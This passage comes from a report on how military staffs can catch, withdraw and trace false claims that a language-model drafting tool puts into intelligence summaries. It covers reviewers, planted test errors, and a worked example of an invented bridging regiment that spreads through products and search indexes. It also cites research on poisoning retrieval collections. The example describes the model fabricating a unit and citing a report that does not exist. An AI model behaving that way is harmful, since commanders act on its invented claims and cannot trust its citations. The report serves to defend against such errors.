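This is too slow for every line, so it is best kept for claims that could affect where people are sent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact source paragraph makes checking easier, but the model's own reasoning usually does not.

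### A reviewer who did not write the prompt

The officer who wrote the prompt chose the question, has already read the answer once or twice, and probably wants to finish. All three mechanisms therefore affect that officer more strongly than they affect a new reader. No published experiment seems to have compared prompt writers with separate reviewers of the same draft, so the case for a separate reviewer rests on studies like those of the Army analysts and the fingerprint examiners.

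Adding a second reviewer does not automatically reduce errors. In another flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews, whose members shared the same displays and aid, made as many automation errors as people working alone. They also found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A staff should therefore expect training to help a reviewer reject a false line, but not to help them notice that the draft has left out the metal floats.

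The reviewer should therefore start from different material. The fingerprint study suggests giving the reviewer the claim and its source while withholding the conclusion the claim supports and, if possible, what the commander hopes to hear. The reviewer can see the prompt afterwards. If it was a request for evidence of a crossing, somebody should ask the system for evidence against one and read the reports it returns.

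On a small team, an officer may have to review their own draft. They can at least start by reading the reports, though they will still want the draft to be right.

### Listing rival explanations

Intelligence agencies have long taught formal methods for countering bias. The Cipher Brief traces them to Cold War analysts such as Sherman Kent and Richards Heuer, who thought analysts were as prone to bias as anybody else. Heuer's best-known method is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and the evidence, then marks whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favor.

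The *Halvard* shows why this is attractive. The pumps might be for a waterworks, a refinery or a uranium enrichment plant. Crates labelled "pumps" fit all three equally well, so they don't help tell them apart. A staff that writes this down is less likely to treat the crates as evidence of a weapons programme.

Tests of ACH are less encouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people work through a complicated case, half of them with ACH. It reduced confirmation bias only among people without professional experience of analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just trained in ACH with others from the same intake who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In a related paper, Dhami and colleagues (2019) examined the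 written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in ACH had not followed all its steps.

Mandel and his colleagues had more success when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%. A staff could use the averaging step by having two or three analysts judge an important claim separately before they discuss it.

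ACH also assumes that the evidence is real. If the invented regiment enters the table, it will count against every explanation in which the enemy stays put, and the neat layout will make it look more credible. Reviewers therefore have to check the citation first. Comparing rival explanations is most useful for catching wrong inferences from true reports.

### Planting false claims

A staff can test its reviewers by inserting false claims into drafts and counting how many they catch. Airport security does something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

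Research on medical peer review suggests that reviewers of planning products will miss more errors than commanders expect. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine in the first paper, and training improved later results only slightly.

Planted claims may also improve the review itself, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If false lines are rare in a good system's drafts, planting some would make them more common.

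The catch rate gives a rough estimate of what remains. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the planted claims and also find *R* real errors, then

$$\text{real errors left}\approx R\left(\frac{1}{c}-1\right)$$

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted claims, so the catch rate *c* is 0.7, and find seven real errors. About three more real errors probably remain. With only 20 planted claims, however, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Planting 100 and catching 70 would narrow the range to 60% to 79%.

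The estimate assumes that planted claims are as hard to catch as the model's real fabrications. Claims invented by an officer may be too obvious, so the best source is the staff's log of fabrications its model has produced, with the names and places changed. The planted claims should include wrong inferences and statements that omit the source's uncertainty, as well as invented units.

A false claim planted to test reviewers could still be in the product when it is released. Someone other than the reviewer has to keep the list of planted claims, and software should block release while any of them is still in the text. The software can find them only if their wording has not changed, so the staff should plant them after a model has edited the draft for the last time. Planting claims in a real target nomination file is too risky, so the staff should use copies of old files for the test.

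### Marking machine-written text

The evidence is mixed on whether labelling model-written passages is a useful precaution. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) had nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain judge news headlines. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people believe it less, whether it was true or false and even when a person had written it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* reports that studies of such disclosures have found conflicting effects on perceived accuracy. In the labelling experiment with 2,784 people, some who knew that a suggestion came from an AI still did not correct its errors.

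A general label also loses its meaning once most products carry it. If every paragraph of the morning summary says "AI-assisted", readers will soon stop noticing the label.

The cadets responded to information about how well the adviser had been tested, which suggests a better label. A mark on each sentence could record whether and how a person has checked it, such as "compared with Report 4, 10 April, duty analyst" or "nobody has checked this". The second reviewer would then know where to start, and the unchecked lines would stay visible in the working draft until somebody dealt with them.

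Such marks are useful only if the reviewer has actually done the checks. An officer with forty sentences to clear before the morning briefing can mark them all without opening a report. Planting false claims in the draft would expose this, because some of them would come back marked as checked.

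## Withdrawing a false claim after the product has gone out

Even a good review misses some false claims, so a staff needs a way to withdraw them after the product has gone out. This is harder than correcting a draft, because by then other people may have copied the claim into documents the staff does not control.

### How one line spreads

Suppose the morning summary of 10 April goes out with the invented line about the 9th Bridging Regiment.

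| Date | Where the claim appears | How it reads | What it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April, morning | The staff's summary | The 9th Bridging Regiment has reached Velna | A resident's report of 2 March, which does not exist |
| 10 April, evening | The higher headquarters' summary | The enemy has moved its 9th Bridging Regiment to Velna | The staff's summary |
| 11 April | The order of battle | 9th Bridging Regiment, Velna barracks | The higher headquarters' summary |
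| 12 April | A briefing slide | A bridging symbol beside the river | Nothing |
| 13 April | A new draft estimate | Several reports place the 9th Bridging Regiment at Velna | Both summaries and the order of battle |

The last row comes from the staff's own drafting system, which adds finished products to the collection it searches. When an officer asks on 13 April how the tanks could cross the river, the search returns three passages about a bridging regiment, and the model bases its answer on them. On 10 April, a checker could have rejected the line by looking for the resident's report. By 13 April, the line passes all four citation-test questions because the summaries exist, contain the words, support the claim and are newer than anything else on the subject.

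The search may even favour these passages, because summaries share the vocabulary of the staff's questions. Sunhao Dai and colleagues (2024) also found that neural search systems tended to rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning. When Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023) added false passages written by a model to the collections behind several question-answering systems, performance fell by up to 87%. They did this deliberately and on a large scale, so one accidental line would do much less damage.

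Finished products also feed reports that leave the headquarters. According to Ars Technica, Emil Michael described drafting a report to Congress with AI, and his first step was "Let me load all the papers onto it." If one of those papers contains a false claim, Congress may receive that claim in the report.

Delay makes a withdrawal harder because each copy can lead to others. If every product containing the claim leads on average to *r* new ones a day, the number after *n* days is

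$$N=(1+r)^n$$

At *r* = 0.5, there are about five products after four days and 17 after a week. Nobody has measured *r* for a headquarters, and real growth would slow as readers lost interest in the subject. Still, a staff that acts on the first day may have only one or two products to track down.

### The fabricator notice of 2002

American intelligence agencies failed to withdraw a false claim two decades before chatbots came into wide use. In early 2002, the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, told the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) about an Iraqi who said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile biological laboratories to evade inspectors. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making things up, and in May 2002 the DIA sent out a notice calling him a fabricator.

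The claim survived because the DIA never recalled the report, and its computers did not attach the notice to it. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. Analysts were using the claim again by July 2002. In October it went into the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, where it seemed to corroborate Curveball, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used it in his speech to the UN Security Council. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but he did not know that the claim came from the same source, and nobody told Powell about the notice.

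The fabricator was a person, but a line invented by a model would have survived in the same way, because the failure was in how the agencies kept their records.

### Stopping use and saving the evidence

Whoever first doubts a claim should send a hold to everyone who received the product, quoting the line, explaining that the staff is checking it, and asking readers not to repeat it. They should send it on suspicion, because proof can take months. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was "all false", but the agency recalled it only in 2004. Senior managers were reluctant partly because they feared disavowing him and then finding that his story was true. A hold avoids that dilemma because the staff can easily lift it.

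A hold can also do harm. If the enemy really had brought engineers to Velna, a commander who ignored them for a day might lose the crossing site. The hold should therefore leave existing precautions in place and stop only new uses of the claim, such as a strike or another summary.

Somebody has to copy the records before anyone starts cleaning up. These include the prompt, the model's name, version and settings, the passages the search returned, every draft, the reviewers' marks and the name of the officer who released the product. The staff cannot recreate them later by running the prompt again, because the model may answer differently and the collection it searched will have changed.

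With these records, an investigator can tell whether the model invented the regiment, took it from a retrieved passage, or took it from the officer's question. Each cause needs a different repair. The public account of the Chinese ship report leaves its cause uncertain, largely because CNN could not identify the model or see the chat. The copies must carry the highest classification of anything in them, so a staff should decide in advance where to store them.

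### Finding and correcting every copy

An analyst can list the products that cite the summary, then the products that cite those, and so on until the list stops growing. This requires a system that can look up which products cite a document, as well as which documents a product cites. As late as March 2005, American intelligence agencies had no electronic way to find which papers and briefings had relied on a given source.

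At Velna, the citations lead from the summary to the higher headquarters' version, the order of battle and the draft estimate, but not to the slide, which cites nothing. A text search for the regiment's number also misses the slide, because it shows only a symbol. The staff has to ask everyone who has given a briefing since 10 April.

Each product on the list then needs a recall or a correction. A recall withdraws the whole document, which suits a report containing only the false claim. A correction is enough for a summary with one false line among forty. The notice has to be attached to the record that people will open. After the Iraq failure, the DIA began reissuing fabricators' reports with notices attached.

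Science has the same problem, although journals publish their retractions. Jodi Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of the 112 later papers whose citations they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction.

A correction can also sit in the wrong database for years. In 2019, before the American strike on the school in Minab, an analyst noticed that the site had changed since the military classified it as a naval facility, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The analyst recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school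 strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame people rather than AI for the strike, but a correction to a model's false claim can get stuck in the same way.

The staff has to remake any judgement that rested on the withdrawn claim. In April 2003 the CIA recalled three reports, based on forged documents, about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The agency did not tell its director until mid-June that the remaining reporting was too weak to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. At Velna, the staff has to redo any forecast that the tanks will cross by Friday, leaving out the regiment.

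The staff must also avoid withdrawing more than the false claim. The regiment was invented, but the resident's report of metal floats still stands. An officer who reads only that the bridging regiment was an error could conclude that the enemy has no means of crossing, which no report supports either.

### Removing the line from the searchable collection

A drafting system may still retrieve a false claim after the staff corrects the document, because the index may hold the old passage and the system may have saved an earlier answer or an agent's notes. The staff has to remove each of these and move the original product to an archive that investigators can search but the drafting system cannot. Someone should then ask the system the question that brought the line back on 13 April, in several wordings, to check that the line no longer appears. Any other headquarters that keeps its own copy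 of the collection has to do the same.

Adding the correction notice to the collection the model searches can reintroduce the false claim. A search about bridging at Velna will probably return the sentence "Nobody has reported the 9th Bridging Regiment at Velna" because it closely matches the question, and a model that combines it with other passages may drop the "nobody". It is safer to keep withdrawn claims in a separate register and have software check each draft against it before release. This check would also catch the claim if an ally's summary brought it back.

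Models do not reliably notice withdrawals by themselves. Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 academic articles that had been retracted or had drawn other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned the problem. That was a small model, and a newer one with web search would probably do better on published papers. But it could not find out that a secret summary had been withdrawn unless the staff had given it the register.

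If developers have trained the model further on the staff's own products, the false claim may persist in the model even after the documents containing it are deleted. The most dependable remedy is to return to a version from before that training.

### Telling the people who acted on it

A commander who moved artillery to cover the crossing site needs a direct message that names the decision, such as "You moved two batteries on 11 April because of a regiment that nobody had reported." The message should ask for a reply so the staff knows the commander has read it. Passing it up through several offices may weaken it. Before the Iraq war, doubts about Curveball were softened when they were put in writing and as they rose through the CIA's hierarchy.

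A commander who reads and believes the notice may still reason from the withdrawn claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence of misinformation. In experiments by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did this less when they also received another explanation, such as arson.

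Warnings also help somewhat. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) found that a detailed warning about continued influence reduced it, while a general reminder that people don't always check facts worked less well. Adding an alternative explanation to the detailed warning reduced the effect further but did not remove it. A standard footer such as "AI can make mistakes" resembles the general reminder, so staffs should not expect much from it.

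Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with about 6,500 participants and found that false claims had, on average, a slight influence after being corrected, with a correlation of about 0.05. The influence was larger when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late. All three conditions are common in a headquarters. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original error, which is a good reason for the staff that released the product to sign the withdrawal.

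The bridging regiment explained how the tanks could cross, so withdrawing the claim about it leaves the same kind of gap as the empty closet. The staff should fill that gap as far as the evidence allows. For example, the notice could say that the drafting model added the regiment without a report to support it, that the bridge is still down, and that a resident's mention of metal floats is unconfirmed.

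### What the rules require

No common American rule covers these steps, and no single standard covers checking AI output, according to officials who spoke to CNN. One source told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire, according to Outlook India.

For a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects to examine how well the department follows its own AI guidance. The guidance consists mainly of six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum, including verification and real-time monitoring. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment,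 according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", and not a department instruction.

The survey provides only indirect evidence about drafting tools. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and their tasks included finding targets and processing surveillance. The answers about monitoring are still a bad sign, because an organisation that does not monitor a tool it is using is unlikely to count the false lines the tool writes.

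The Pentagon also has few people to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its 10 positions in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April. The working council that brings the department's components together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's warning that the council could stall again without a charter, leaving the department unable to settle problems such as differing interpretations of the guidance. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staffing but had done neither by 22 October, though only eight days had passed.

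According to Military Times, Congressman Don Bacon complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Rules in the United States, Britain and NATO assign responsibility differently. The ODNI directive on AI, described earlier, covers the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its Directive 5148.13 of 2017 governs the reporting of improper intelligence activities. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024. NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021.

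| Text | Logging, labelling or reporting errors | Who is answerable for a false line |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's directive on AI | Agencies tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data | The staff who produced the analysis |
| Pentagon principles and tenets | Traceable methods, and monitoring after deployment | Personnel in general, with nobody named |
| Pentagon Directive 5148.13 | Staff report intelligence activities that may break the law or policy | Nobody, if the error broke no rule |
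| Britain's JSP 936 | Defence organisations manage the risks of an AI system throughout its use | A senior officer responsible for the organisation's AI, not for a particular sentence |
| NATO's principles | Traceable and understandable AI | A human, whom each nation has to identify |

None of these texts appears to explain how a staff should withdraw a false claim, or to require it to warn other users of the same model. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

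Maj. Jeremy DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, proposes a more specific rule for his service in *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*. The proposal has no official force. Each document written with generative AI would disclose that fact, cite each generated passage, and state that a human had verified the generated text. Writers would have to leave out anything they could not confirm from another source. DeLaCerda borrows the verification statement from American courts, where some judges require lawyers to attest that a person has checked any text drafted by AI.

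DeLaCerda's certificate would promise verification "by a human" instead of "by the author", because the officer who drafts a military document often doesn't sign it. That is practical, but it weakens the comparison with the courts, where a judge knows which lawyer signed the certificate and can punish that person. DeLaCerda's certificate would be easier to enforce if it named the officer who did the checking.

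According to LawAI, a research institute, Congress has ordered a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI to deliver a report by 31 January 2027 that includes a policy on how the department evaluates, governs and limits the risks of such systems. The committee is to prepare the department for AI more capable than today's, so it may not address false claims in a morning summary.

Until a higher authority settles the matter, a command can assign responsibility in its own standing orders. The officer who released the summary of 10 April would be responsible for its claim about the 9th Bridging Regiment, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The higher headquarters would be responsible for repeating the claim without asking for the resident's report. A named post on each shift, such as the duty intelligence officer, would have authority to send a hold without the author's consent.

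Punishing every error would encourage officers to keep quiet about false claims and let them spread. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A command could offer the same protection to an officer who reports a false claim, with a much shorter deadline.
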